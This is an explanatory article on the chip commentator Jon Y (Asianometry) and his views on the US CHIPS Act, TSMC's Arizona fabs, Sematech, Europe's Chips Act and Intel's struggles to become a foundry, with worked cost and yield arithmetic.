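# Jon Y (Asianometry) on the CHIPS Act, TSMC Arizona and rebuilding US chipmaking

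## Jon Y, the CHIPS Act and earlier chip subsidies

Jon Y, also known as Jon Yu, makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel from Taiwan about how companies manufacture computer chips and why some countries have a chip industry while others tried and failed. The United States invented the chip and still designs many of the best ones, but it relies on Taiwan to make most of the advanced ones. Since 2022 the US government has paid companies to build chip factories at home, mainly through that year's CHIPS and Science Act (the CHIPS Act). Much of this effort depends on TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which is building in Arizona, and on Intel, the American chipmaker that now wants to make other companies' chips as well as its own. Jon Y has said a lot about both companies but fairly little about the law.

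### Background and method

Jon Y grew up in Southern California and worked in Silicon Valley for about ten years, mostly in marketing and advertising. In Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, he says he also spent half a year trying to be a programmer, which went badly. He applied for jobs in four Asian cities and took the best offer, in Taipei. He expected to stay six months, but had been there eight years by the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with Jon Yu About YouTube and Making Semiconductors* in January 2025. Asianometry began as tourism videos for his mother. He started covering chips because TSMC is hard to overlook in Taiwan and because his father designs analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound.

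His videos are scripted essays based on his reading. He went through about 30 papers and three textbooks for one on superconductors, he said in an August 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, he said he usually starts with the history of a technology and works up from articles to papers to textbooks. He added that there was still much he did not know.

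That makes him strong on how a process works and how an industry developed, but weaker, as he admits, on what is currently happening inside a company. He told Stratechery "they're never going to tell me" about the causes of TSMC's production problems, then gave his general understanding. Asked what makes one of TSMC's equipment suppliers irreplaceable, he said nobody had told him.

Jon Y also has a business tie to his best-known interviewer, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the technology business. In January 2025, Stratechery added Asianometry to its paid bundle. The videos stay free, and subscribers also get transcripts and podcast versions. Jon Y had already spent a year turning Thompson's articles into videos. The interview that accompanied the deal is one of the fullest records of Jon Y's views on chipmaking, but it is a friendly conversation between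 partners.

### Fabs, foundries, nodes and yield

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company, or a division of one, that makes chips designed by other companies. Jon Y compares a foundry to a restaurant that cooks the customer's recipe. TSMC is the largest foundry, while Intel made only chips it had designed itself for most of its history.

Inside the fab, machines deposit a thin layer of material on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch the pattern into the layer, and then repeat the cycle. Other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and later layers add the metal wiring. Fabs print the smallest patterns on the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

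A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N3 or Intel's 18A. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge. The "3 nanometres" associated with N3 is no longer a measurement of anything in particular, and Jon Y calls such numbers a marketing term. He describes a node as an accumulation of steps that already work, with engineers adding new steps and keeping only those that pass.

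Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is hard to keep high because making a chip takes so many steps. Jon Y puts N3 at something like 700 or 800 steps and has heard that N2, the next node, takes about 20% more. Suppose a node has 750 steps and each one leaves 99.9% of the chips working. The final yield is 0.999 to the power of 750, or about 47%. If each step leaves 99.99% working, the yield is about 93%. With 20% more steps, or 900, the same two rates give yields of roughly 41% and 91%.

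This is a simplification because it treats every step as equally risky and independent, and it ignores chip size, even though a large chip is more likely than a small one to have a defect. Jon Y believes that yield problems come mostly from newly introduced steps and from steps that interact badly. If he is right, a company that copies a proven node into a new building starts with most of those problems solved, unlike a company bringing up a new node.

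### How the CHIPS Act pays

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, $13 billion for research and workforce training, and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*. Kim and Khan both helped distribute the money.

The Department of Commerce chooses which companies receive the subsidies. Dan Kim, who was chief economist of the office in charge, recalled in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that there were about 500 potential applications, far more than the budget could cover. To choose among them, officials first had to decide what they meant by economic and national security and how to measure it. Their published goals included two clusters of leading-edge fabs for logic chips (processors), along with memory and the older types of chips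 used in cars and weapons.

A successful applicant first signs a preliminary memorandum with the Commerce Department, which sets out an amount and conditions but binds neither side. Officials then review the company's finances and building plans, and the two sides write a contract. TSMC signed its memorandum in April 2024 and its contract in November. These contracts tie payments to construction and production milestones, so a company that stalls stops receiving money. Nearly every announcement includes the words "up to" because an award is a maximum, and the sum paid by any given date may be much lower.

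Any company whose project meets the statutory definition can claim the tax credit without such bargaining, and no overall budget limits the total. A 2025 law raised the rate to 35% for projects that enter service after that year, as BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies* explains. Companies can take the credit as a direct payment. At 35%, about $111 billion of qualifying investment would earn credits equal to the entire $39 billion subsidy budget. Companies have announced more than $825 billion of US chip projects since the CHIPS Act passed, so the credit may well exceed the subsidies, though not all announced projects get built and not all of their cost qualifies.

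To qualify for the credit, however, a fab must begin construction by 31 December 2026, though it can open years later. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* that the senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill on 19 November 2026 to extend the deadline by five years. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders from both parties had called for an extension in August. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to run to 2032. He argues that choosing a site, getting permits and building take years, so a long guarantee does more for new investment than a brief rise in the rate. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an extension, arguing that letting the credit lapse is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising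 data centres and the AI build-out.

Commerce is still signing research awards, but they have moved away from big fabs. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million. GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million for equipment that moves data by light. Of two smaller firms, one could get up to $245 million for AI memory and the other up to $140 million for machines that stack and connect chips. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the change because he thinks the US will never be self-sufficient in chips and should pay for the bottlenecks. He also praises the funding for avoiding permanent state ownership, which is hard to reconcile with its terms. Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, reported that Commerce takes a minority stake in each of the seven companies as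 a condition of the money. The government had taken about 10% of Intel a year earlier.

Final awards followed in the autumn for other technologies, but they won't add leading-edge fab capacity soon. Four firms will share up to $389 million for research on power semiconductors, which control electric current, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reports that Diraq, a quantum computing company, will get up to $38 million under an agreement dated 24 November.

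### His nearest remarks to a verdict

Jon Y gives no overall verdict on the CHIPS Act in his interviews with Stratechery, Hear This Idea, Asian Century Stocks or ChinaTalk. He comes closest in the 2023 Hear This Idea interview, when the hosts asked whether Taiwan could match American subsidies and tax breaks. He replied that TSMC does not pay much tax anyway, and that it instead asks Taiwan's government for help with clearing land and with utilities: "Can you get me more power? Can you get me more water?" He said TSMC gets this help far more easily in Taiwan than in America, and he thinks it matters more than a tax break.

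The point about land, water and power is serious, since grants don't speed up permits. The point about tax is weaker against the American credit than it seems, because a company that takes the credit as a direct payment gets cash even if it owes little tax. He was also speaking before Commerce had awarded TSMC anything.

In the same conversation he described how the law looked from Taiwan, where people see TSMC as a matter of national pride. With an election coming, he said, there was a lot of talk there about America stealing it. He offered this as a personal impression from watching television and said he was no political analyst.

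### Sematech

Jon Y has given more attention to earlier subsidies, including Sematech, the American precedent that supporters of the CHIPS Act cite most. Fourteen US chipmakers formed this research consortium in 1987 and 1988, with government support, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, call it perhaps the most significant private consortium of its kind in almost two decades. Jon Y has made a 35-minute audio episode called "Did Sematech Save the American Semiconductor Industry?" and an earlier video called "How America Won Back Semiconductors from Japan". *All Things That Use Semiconductors CHIPS*, a web page that collects his videos, reproduces their public descriptions. The episode's description notes only that it is audio, and the earlier video's description mentions that his previous video left Japan's industry at the peak of its powers.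 Neither the descriptions nor the titles show what he concluded about Sematech.

The evidence is mixed. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the consortium with helping to revive the industry. The Department of Defense put in $500 million over five years, and the members matched it. The members had planned to do joint research on making chips, but soon turned to helping their suppliers build better machines. About 220 of the 650 to 700 staff were engineers on loan, who brought their companies' methods and took new ones home. Members also compared some 50 measures of factory performance anonymously. One member found that it paid the most for electricity and used the figures to get a lower rate.

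Sematech failed when it tried to rescue a single American company. It invested $75 million in GCA, which made wafer steppers, the lithography machines of the day, but GCA still closed. CSIS concludes from this that the US could not build a supply chain from domestic firms alone, and notes that the CHIPS Act allows work with trusted foreign partners.

It is hard to say how much of the recovery Sematech caused, because Washington imposed major trade measures against Japan in the same years. Sematech is also a poor precedent for the largest part of the CHIPS Act, the $39 billion for fabs, because its charter barred it from making chips for sale. Its success is some evidence about the research money, but almost none about whether the $39 billion can produce fabs that cover their own costs.

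Jon Y's explanation of how copper wiring spread among American chipmakers fits the more successful part of this record. IBM worked out how to wire chips with copper, and other American companies soon followed. He told Stratechery that the knowledge spread partly through employees who changed jobs and partly through organisations where companies mix. He said the big ideas travel this way, while each company keeps the small details, which make the money, to itself. On that account, a consortium can raise the general level of a whole industry and still leave one firm well ahead of the rest.

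He was harsher about a Taiwanese attempt at cooperation. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, the state-backed laboratory that TSMC came out of, tried to get the island's small memory-chip makers to work together against Samsung. He called it "a massive failure", because large producers have an advantage in memory and Samsung had the money to keep investing.

### The European Chips Act

Jon Y's plainest judgment on a modern chip subsidy is the title of his June 2026 video, "The EU Chips Act is a Failure". *Beyond the European Chips Act* (Insisa, 2026) reports that the European Chips Act of 2023 mobilised 43 billion euros in EU subsidies and national state aid, aiming to double Europe's share of world chip capacity from roughly 10% to 20% by 2030. The details of the video come from *EU Chips Act 1.0* (2026), an AI-generated summary, so the wording is not his and the emphasis may not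 be either.

According to that summary, he argues that the act repeated a 2013 strategy that also aimed for a 20% share and failed because it lacked state money and industry support for the target. Officials drafted the new act hurriedly during the pandemic chip shortage, without properly reviewing the earlier failure. For fabs, the act relied mostly on reallocated funds and on letting national governments subsidise companies themselves. Intel then cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany. The EU's Court of Auditors expects a share of 11.7% in 2030, so the gain would be less than a fifth of what was intended.

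According to the summary, he also objects to the goal itself, because Europe pursued leading-edge chips and neglected older ones, along with packaging, the stage that turns a finished chip into a usable component. The consequences became clear when the Dutch government seized control of Nexperia, a maker of older chips, from its Chinese owners.

*Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also finds that the European Chips Act underdelivered, both in the money it raised and in how governments coordinated the spending. The European Commission proposed a second Chips Act on 3 June 2026. The criticism about money does not apply to the United States, where Congress appropriated tens of billions of dollars for chipmaking. The criticism about neglecting older chips and packaging applies only partly, since American officials included older chips among their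 goals and have recently been funding packaging.

According to the summary, he recommends something like Japan's approach for the second act, which combines a TSMC joint venture and Rapidus, a new state-backed company trying to reach the leading edge. He had been much less respectful of Rapidus in January 2025, when he told Stratechery that he and Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, liked to call it a maker of "fine artisanal wafers". He had no doubt that Japan could make about ten perfect wafers at the N2 level, but he was not sure that it could make 10,000.

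## TSMC's Arizona fabs: workers, costs and results

TSMC can already make leading-edge wafers by the hundred thousand. It is now trying to make them outside Taiwan, in Phoenix, Arizona, with newly hired workers and at a cost its customers will accept. Jon Y has made two related videos. "Will Young Americans Want to Work in Semiconductor Manufacturing?" dates from about 2022, before the first fab opened. "America's Semiconductor Boom is Real" came out in October 2025, after he went to Phoenix for the trade show SEMICON West.

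### From $12 billion to $265 billion

In May 2020 TSMC announced a single Arizona fab costing $12 billion. By April 2024 it was planning three, for $65 billion. SemiVision's *TSMC and Nvidia Fuel the Rise of U.S. AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, added $100 billion at the White House in March 2025 for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC added another $100 billion on an earnings call in July 2026. TechSoda's *Inside TSMC’s $265 Billion US Chip Gambit* counts four more fabs in that announcement, while TSMC says only "several", for 2-nanometre chips and smaller.

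These totals are plans, and much of the money will go to fabs that TSMC has yet to build. Only the first fab, which makes N4 chips, is in production. Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona* describes a site with more than 3,000 employees in late 2025, producing chips for Apple and Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. By mid-2025, TSMC had finished the building for the second fab, which will make N3 chips. According to TrendForce, Wei wanted to bring its production forward by several quarters. Production had been planned for 2028, so that points to 2027. The fourth fab will make N2 chips and their successor, A16, and the fifth and sixth will make even newer chips.

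TSMC postponed the first fab's start from mid-2024 to 2025, but early production was running by October 2024, so the delay was shorter than many people expected. A dispute with construction unions in 2023 ended within a few months. Permit problems took longer to resolve because Phoenix had never had a fab of this kind. Wei said TSMC spent about $35 million on specialists, who worked with local officials to write some 18,000 rules. A manager at United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese builder of fabs, expected one electrical inspection to take a day, but it took three months.

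This supports Jon Y's 2023 remark that TSMC gets help with land and utilities more easily in Taiwan. Permits take about twice as long in the US as in Taiwan, which sets a maximum time for some approvals. But Phoenix only had to write most of those rules once, so later fabs on the same site should take less time to build.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department finalized an award to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion plan it supported. The investment tax credit should be worth considerably more than the grants.

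### Who will work there

*All Things That Use Semiconductors CHIPS* reproduces the description of Jon Y's video on young Americans. The description offers "just a few thoughts" on careers in chip manufacturing but doesn't give his answer to the question in the video's title. He has discussed related topics in interviews. He told Stratechery that perhaps five or ten people in America understand a given type of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that holds a printed pattern on the wafer. He said a Japanese company can tell a group of PhDs to study it for 30 years. In a conversation with Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, he doubted that Chinese recruiters could lure engineers from TSMC with higher salaries alone.

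TSMC has no such hold on engineers in Phoenix. For a 2024 article in the technology magazine Rest of World, the journalist Viola Zhou interviewed more than 20 current and former TSMC employees, both American and Taiwanese. They described 12-hour days, some weekend work, and managers who shamed Americans in front of their colleagues.

In ChinaTalk's *Culture Clash in TSMC's Phoenix Fab*, Zhou explained how the problems made each other worse. The Americans got poor training, partly because much of the work was in Mandarin. One drew Chinese characters by hand into translation software because TSMC didn't allow staff to upload pictures of production materials. Managers found the Americans argumentative and keen to leave at five, so they gave the work to Taiwanese colleagues, who then resented the extra load. Many of those colleagues were on company visas and couldn't easily change jobs.

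Five former employees also told Zhou that engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked data. Her impression was that this came mostly from bad management, with engineers inventing numbers when managers demanded measurements the engineers thought irrelevant.

The economics writer Noah Smith replied in the Noahpinion post *Who's afraid of East Asian management culture?*. He praised the reporting but thought it was far too early to call the project a "debacle", as the headline did. His explanation is mostly about pay. The median TSMC employee earned about $105,000 in 2021, including a bonus, nearly five times Taiwan's average full-time salary of about $22,000. That lets TSMC take its pick of Taiwanese engineers. In America it would have to compete with Apple, where Smith said a typical hardware engineer earned $200,000 to $300,000, and with Google, where software engineers earned even more.

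Smith cites the precedent of Japanese carmakers, which began building in America on a large scale in the 1980s and taught their methods to American workers. Later comparisons found only very small differences between cars built in the two countries. This suggests that Americans can learn the work, but mistakes are harder to fix in a fab. A car plant can refit a bad door, while a fab usually has to scrap a wafer it ruins at step 300.

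Smith and Zhou disagree less than their headlines suggest. Zhou also thinks that much of the clash is economic, and that Americans complain more because they can afford to lose the job. The fab's later progress supports Smith's view of the word "debacle", but it doesn't show that American staff did the work unaided. In January 2025, Stratechery asked Jon Y whether the Arizona fabs would be worth much if Taiwan's stopped. He thought they would, and the first reason he gave was that there were "so many Taiwanese over there working on it".

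Local hiring has grown since the early days. Nearly all of United Integrated Services' 380 employees in Arizona are local hires. TSMC offers free training for technicians, who don't need a college degree. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) still treats a steady supply of skilled workers as necessary for running American fabs at scale.

### WaferTech and Morris Chang's prediction

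TSMC first tried making chips in America in 1996, when it set up WaferTech, a fab in Camas, Washington, with three of its customers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, expected costs close to Taiwan's and later called that expectation "extremely naive". *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) recounts that almost every cost exceeded the estimates and that operations took four years to settle down. Even then, profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan.

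That figure can be read in two ways. Suppose a wafer sells for $100 and costs $50 to make in Taiwan, for a margin of 50%. If the American margin is a quarter lower, it is 37.5%, and the wafer costs $62.50 to make in America, 25% more than in Taiwan. If the margin is 25 percentage points lower, the wafer costs $75, or 50% more. WaferTech did badly on either reading, but the second would be a much worse sign for Arizona.

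In 2022 Chang called the new American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". He said tens of billions of dollars in subsidies wouldn't be enough, and that the US would make somewhat more chips but at a unit cost too high to compete with factories like TSMC's. He also said TSMC was building in Arizona because the US government had urged it to.

The weak point in this argument is that Arizona's main competitor is TSMC itself, which sets the prices of both Arizona and Taiwanese wafers. Nikkei Asia's sources said TSMC had told customers that it would raise prices on its most advanced nodes, mainly because of the cost of expanding overseas. Customers who buy only Taiwanese wafers would then help pay for the Arizona fabs. Even if Chang is right about the high unit cost, the fabs could still sell everything they make.

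### Why the wafers cost only somewhat more

TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) estimates that a wafer costs TSMC just under 10% more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan. TechInsights argues that the much higher figures in circulation confuse the cost of a fab with the cost of a wafer. One of those figures, 150%, is a rule of thumb for building the first fab at a new site with an unskilled workforce. The 150% evidently means one and a half times the Taiwanese cost, because TechInsights ranks it below "double".

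Machines account for well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer, and a fab in Phoenix uses much the same machines as one in Taiwan. Labour costs roughly 200% more in America, but it makes up less than 2% of the total because fabs are so automated. The example below uses those proportions and sets the cost of a Taiwanese wafer at 100. The building's share and the changes in building and other costs are assumptions.

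| Part of the cost | Taiwan | Arizona | What changes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Machines | 70 | 70 | Same price |
| Building | 5 | 10 | Costs twice as much |
| Labour | 1.5 | 4.5 | Costs three times as much |
| Chemicals, power and everything else | 23.5 | 23.5 | Same price |
| Total | 100 | 108 | |

The building costs twice as much and the workers three times as much, yet the wafer costs only 8% more. If the building cost four times as much, the wafer would cost 18% more. If the building only doubled in cost but chemicals and the other inputs cost 20% more, the wafer would cost about 13% more. In July 2025, Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, expected chips from TSMC's US plant to cost 5% to 20% more, according to Bloomberg. All three results fall within that range.

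Patel and colleagues write that certain items make the Arizona fab "many times more expensive" than those in Taiwan. That is compatible with TechInsights' estimate of a 10% difference in cost per wafer only if they mean things like construction, because the difference would be larger if the machines also cost many times more. The estimate comes from a cost model, though chip buyers use that model when they negotiate prices with foundries.

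TSMC expects the first three fabs, at $65 billion, to create 6,000 direct jobs, or about $11 million of investment per job. In the example, raising Arizona's pay by another 50% would add only about 2% to the cost of a wafer. If Smith is right that the workforce problem is mainly about pay, TSMC can afford to fix it. Inexperienced staff could cost TSMC much more than the raise by spoiling wafers or leaving machines idle.

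### Scale

The example assumes both fabs are full. If Arizona processed only 80% as many wafers with the same building and machines, their cost would rise from 80 to 100 per wafer, and the total from 108 to 128. The unused capacity would then add far more to the cost than American wages do.

Jon Y told Hsu that people concentrate on the technology in a fab and miss that the fab is "an economic system". He said most foundries other than TSMC don't process enough wafers to cover their immense capital costs, and they learn less as a result. In his interview with Asian Century Stocks, he said "volume in semiconductors is everything" and that TSMC would run over 10 million wafers that year.

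He also made a video called "The Economics of TSMC's Giga-Fabs". According to its description in *The Asianometry Podcast* (2023), Fab 18 in southern Taiwan has about three times the floor space of the Dallas Cowboys' stadium, and all its phases together would cost nearly $20 billion to build and operate. The description says that ever larger fabs make "a lot of economic sense" for TSMC, but doesn't explain why.

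TSMC sorts its sites by size. Operating costs are high at a site that processes about 10,000 wafers a month, medium at about 25,000, and low at a "gigafab", which processes more than 100,000. The Chip Insider, the newsletter that carried the TechInsights estimate, says large fabs cost less to run partly because they need fewer managers for their output. They also run into yield problems sooner, have more engineers to solve them, and can adopt a solution without resistance from staff at a rival fab who didn't invent it.

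At the 20,000 wafers a month planned in 2020, Arizona would have remained among the expensive sites. TSMC now wants "an independent Gigafab cluster" there, a phrase quoted in Shilov's *TSMC gives an ultra rare video look inside its fabs*. Increasing the investment from $12 billion to $265 billion therefore partly addresses the cost problem, provided that demand for AI chips keeps the fabs full.

Size alone won't reproduce the suppliers around TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, says the company can get anything it needs there within an hour. Patel and colleagues found that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had no facilities in Arizona. Several chemical companies paused their American projects when costs rose, although at least one, LCY Chemical, said in late 2025 that it was ready to start building. Some suppliers now share existing facilities. Sunlit Chemical,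 which has an Arizona plant, stores materials for Kuang Ming, the only supplier of sulphuric acid for TSMC's most advanced chips.

In 2025 a fault at a gas plant run by an outside supplier, Linde, sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas systems. According to figures Patel and colleagues take from the journalist Tim Culpan, the fab's quarterly profit dropped from $140 million to $1.4 million.

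### How real the boom is

Jon Y's October 2025 title says the boom is real, but it doesn't give his reasons or describe what he saw in Phoenix. It also doesn't show that he had changed his mind since 2022, because the earlier video was about whether young people would want the jobs, and someone could doubt they would while fully believing in the investment.

The trade show he attended was the first SEMICON West outside the San Francisco Bay Area and the largest in over 18 years, with 45% more booths and 60% more registrations than in 2024, according to SEMI's *CEO Summit Keynote Series*. Those numbers measure suppliers' interest, though, and the fab's own output is better evidence.

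In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC Arizona, said early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues consider this a good sign but point out that Arizona had two advantages. TSMC had already been making chips on this node in Taiwan for more than two years, so Arizona received a process that worked. Jon Y's account of yield would predict this head start. Most of the early chips were also small, around 100 square millimetres, while the Nvidia processors TSMC was making in Taiwan were close to 800.

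If fatal defects occurred at random, averaging one per 1,000 square millimetres, about 90% of the small chips would work but only 45% of the large ones. TSMC Arizona has since begun making Blackwell processors, which are a harder test than the chips behind Cassidy's figure.

TSMC Arizona reported a profit of NT$16.1 billion in 2025, roughly half a billion US dollars, after a loss of NT$14.3 billion in 2024. Part of that swing is normal for a new fab, which has to pay for staff and machines before it has many wafers to sell. The profit also depends on where TSMC records its research costs. TSMC develops its nodes in Taiwan, and if the Arizona subsidiary pays less than its share of that work, Arizona looks more profitable and Taiwan less so.

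Subsidies can have a large effect too. Suppose a fab buys $10 billion of machines and spreads the cost over five years, or $2 billion a year. If it subtracts a 25% tax credit from the purchase price, the yearly charge falls by $500 million to $1.5 billion. That reduction is about as much as the reported profit for 2025.

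## Intel's manufacturing failures and its attempt to become a foundry

TSMC's Arizona fabs receive processes that already work in Taiwan, while Intel develops its own nodes in the United States and has to get each one working itself. For decades, Intel did this better than anyone. In a January 2025 interview with Stratechery, Jon Y explained how it fell behind, focusing mostly on a single node.

### The 10-nanometre node

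Jon Y says Intel was "really killing it" as recently as 2011. Its 22-nanometre node used FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin of silicon that gives better control over the current than a flat design. He thinks you could argue that Intel was then two generations ahead of TSMC. He won't put a date on when TSMC overtook it, because the two hardly competed before about 2007. TSMC mostly made older kinds of chips, on nodes it had built to suit outside customers. It started pushing towards the leading edge when phones needed faster chips, and Intel missed the phone market.

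Intel worked on its next two nodes, 14 and 10 nanometres, in parallel around 2012 and 2013. Jon Y thinks the company's long run of successes had made it arrogant. EUV would have made the smallest patterns easier to print, but its light source was still far too weak for production. He remembers a slide from an investor meeting where Intel promised to double density at 10 nanometres, which he says "simply was too much".

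The densities Intel published in 2017 imply an even bigger jump. Intel put its 22-nanometre node at 15.3 million transistors per square millimetre, 14 nanometres at 37.5 million and 10 nanometres at 100.8 million, so the last step multiplied density by 2.7. Doubling density requires shrinking a transistor's length and width by about 29% each, while multiplying it by 2.7 requires shrinking them by about 39%.

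The size of the jump to 10 nanometres can't be the whole explanation for Intel's trouble there, because the jump from 22 to 14 was nearly as large, at about 2.5 times, and Intel managed it, though late. Without EUV, the finest layers at 10 nanometres also needed more rounds of patterning than those at 14, and Jon Y blames new steps for many yield problems.

Intel's structure then made the delay worse. Its product teams had already designed chips for a 10-nanometre specification that turned out to be impossible. Engineers design a chip to the exact rules of one node, so they couldn't simply move these designs to another. Jon Y says this "froze the company" for two years while it took the products apart and redesigned them. He thinks this was when designing and making chips in the same company really began to hurt Intel.

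Intel had planned 10-nanometre chips for 2016 but didn't ship them in volume until 2019. Jon Y says TSMC "would never do that sort of thing" because it moves in small steps, year after year. TSMC first introduced its own 10-nanometre node, and by 2018 it was mass-producing N7, which was about as dense as Intel's 10-nanometre node.

### Cobalt or culture

Jon Y says "we don't really know" the technical cause of the failure, because Intel has never been clear about it. He reports that Dylan Patel is "pretty insistent that it was cobalt", which Intel used instead of copper in some of its thinnest wires. This is compatible with the view that Intel's specification was too ambitious, since cobalt was one of the new things in it. But if Patel is right, Intel might have rescued the node by choosing another metal, whereas if the whole specification was too ambitious, fixing the wires would have left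 other problems.

*Intel on the Brink of Death*, also from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, blames Intel's board for the company's decline. It traces the decline much further back, to the board's choice of Paul Otellini, the first chief executive who wasn't an engineer, over Pat Gelsinger. But Otellini ran Intel from 2005 to 2013, a period that includes the 22-nanometre lead Jon Y admires. A node takes years of research, so Otellini may have inherited much of that work, but Jon Y's account still explains the timing better.

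### Why he doubts Intel as a foundry

Jon Y is much blunter about Intel's ability to serve other companies, saying "they don't know how to do Foundry, that is for sure." He repeats Morris Chang's remark that TSMC has learned to dance with 400 partners while Intel "has only danced alone".

He says TSMC's engineers work with photoresist makers to tune each chemical to a particular node. For almost every machine, TSMC asks a second supplier to match the first one's performance at a set price, and promises to buy the machine if it does. Even fairly senior managers in TSMC's lithography area don't know how the machines work, he says, and depend on the equipment makers to tell them. He thinks working with suppliers this way requires a company to be "humble and confident at the same time".

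Outside chip designers depend on a foundry's process design kit, the files and rules that describe what a node can make. If the kit is poor, the foundry can be hard to buy from even when its transistors are excellent. Intel's own designers could get around a poor kit by asking colleagues in the factory for help. SemiAnalysis' *Is Intel Back* calls these habits "in-house manufacturing crutches" and says Intel's designers have to stop relying on them.

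Intel first tried to become a foundry around 2010, when it began taking orders from other companies. It attracted few large customers, bought the most important one, Altera, in 2015, and had largely given up by 2018. Around the time of the interview, Asianometry released three videos about Intel, each 30 to 37 minutes long: "Lessons from Intel's First Foundry", "What Once Saved Intel" and "Intel's Reign of Terror". The titles don't show what lessons he drew.

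Asked whether Intel could catch up with 18A, Jon Y said "I'm not going to answer that", then added that 18A "looks good on a conceptual level". But he said Intel is good at introducing concepts "that no one will pick up". That is too harsh, because the rest of the industry did adopt the FinFET. In the same interview, he also said that Intel's ideas "always pushed the industry forward", and he doubted that TSMC has the culture for such ambitious research. He said everyone wants Intel to become a viable second option.

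Ben Thompson suggested that people were too hard on Intel, which had at least tried to leap ahead. Jon Y partly agreed, but reminded him that Intel had been "an arrogant monopolist" that tried to kill its competitors.

### A chipmaker owned by its customers

If Intel can't become a foundry, its potential customers could try to build one themselves. Jon Y made a 20-minute video called "Can America's Tech Giants Get Together & Start a Chipmaker?" in 2024.

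The owners would bring their own orders, which would help keep the fab full. But the fab would still need a working manufacturing process, and the owners would have to share it with their rivals. WaferTech had three customers as partners, but that didn't keep its costs down.

Some technology companies have bought shares in Intel instead. SoftBank invested $2 billion (Harrison, 2025, *Revisiting the Playbook for America's Foundry*), and Nvidia completed a $5 billion investment at the end of 2025 without promising to use Intel's fabs for its own chips. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December that some foundry customers are considering buying Intel shares to secure future capacity. Prepayments are another possibility, although Intel says it doesn't need to raise money. Buying shares would give customers some of the benefits of a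 joint chipmaker without having to build one from nothing, but they would own only part of a company that also competes with some of them.

### 18A in production

18A introduces two difficult changes at once. The gate, which switches a transistor's current, now surrounds the channel on all sides. The power wires also move from the front of the wafer to the back, which leaves more room for the wires that carry signals. Jon Y said in the interview that moving the power wires depends on bonding wafers together, a relatively young technique. He replied "We shall see about that" when Thompson remarked that Intel was trying to recover from one overambitious leap by making several more, very quickly.

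So far the new leap has gone much better than the old one. Intel shipped its first 18A laptop processors, code-named Panther Lake, at the end of 2025 from production lines in Oregon and Arizona. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for that quarter, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said yields were on plan but "still below where I want them to be". By April they were ahead of plan, according to Intel's *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The second-quarter edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) put 18A output about 25% above target. Intel had also launched its first 18A server processor and cut the cost of its main Panther Lake chip by roughly half since January.

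In November, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported a yield of 70%. How good that is depends on the size of the chip, as with the early figures from Arizona. If the figure refers to chips of 100 square millimetres and defects fall at random, an AI processor of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 0.7 to the power of 8, or about 6%. In practice, designers switch off faulty sections and sell the rest, or build a processor from several small chips. Still, a yield that suits laptop chips may be far too low for a customer that wants very large ones.

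Intel's 18A volume is also modest. In July, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, relayed a report that production had reached 15,000 wafers a month at both sites. Even if that means 15,000 at each, the total is less than a third of one TSMC gigafab's output. By the standard Jon Y applies to foundries, Intel still has a scale problem on 18A, though a smaller one than a year ago.

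### Finding outside customers

Better manufacturing has not yet brought Intel's foundry division much revenue from outside customers. They accounted for about 5% of its revenue in both the fourth quarter of 2025 ($222 million of $4.5 billion) and the second quarter of 2026 ($293 million of $5.8 billion). Some of the $222 million came from US government projects, and some from Altera, which counted as an outside customer only because Intel had just sold a majority stake in it.

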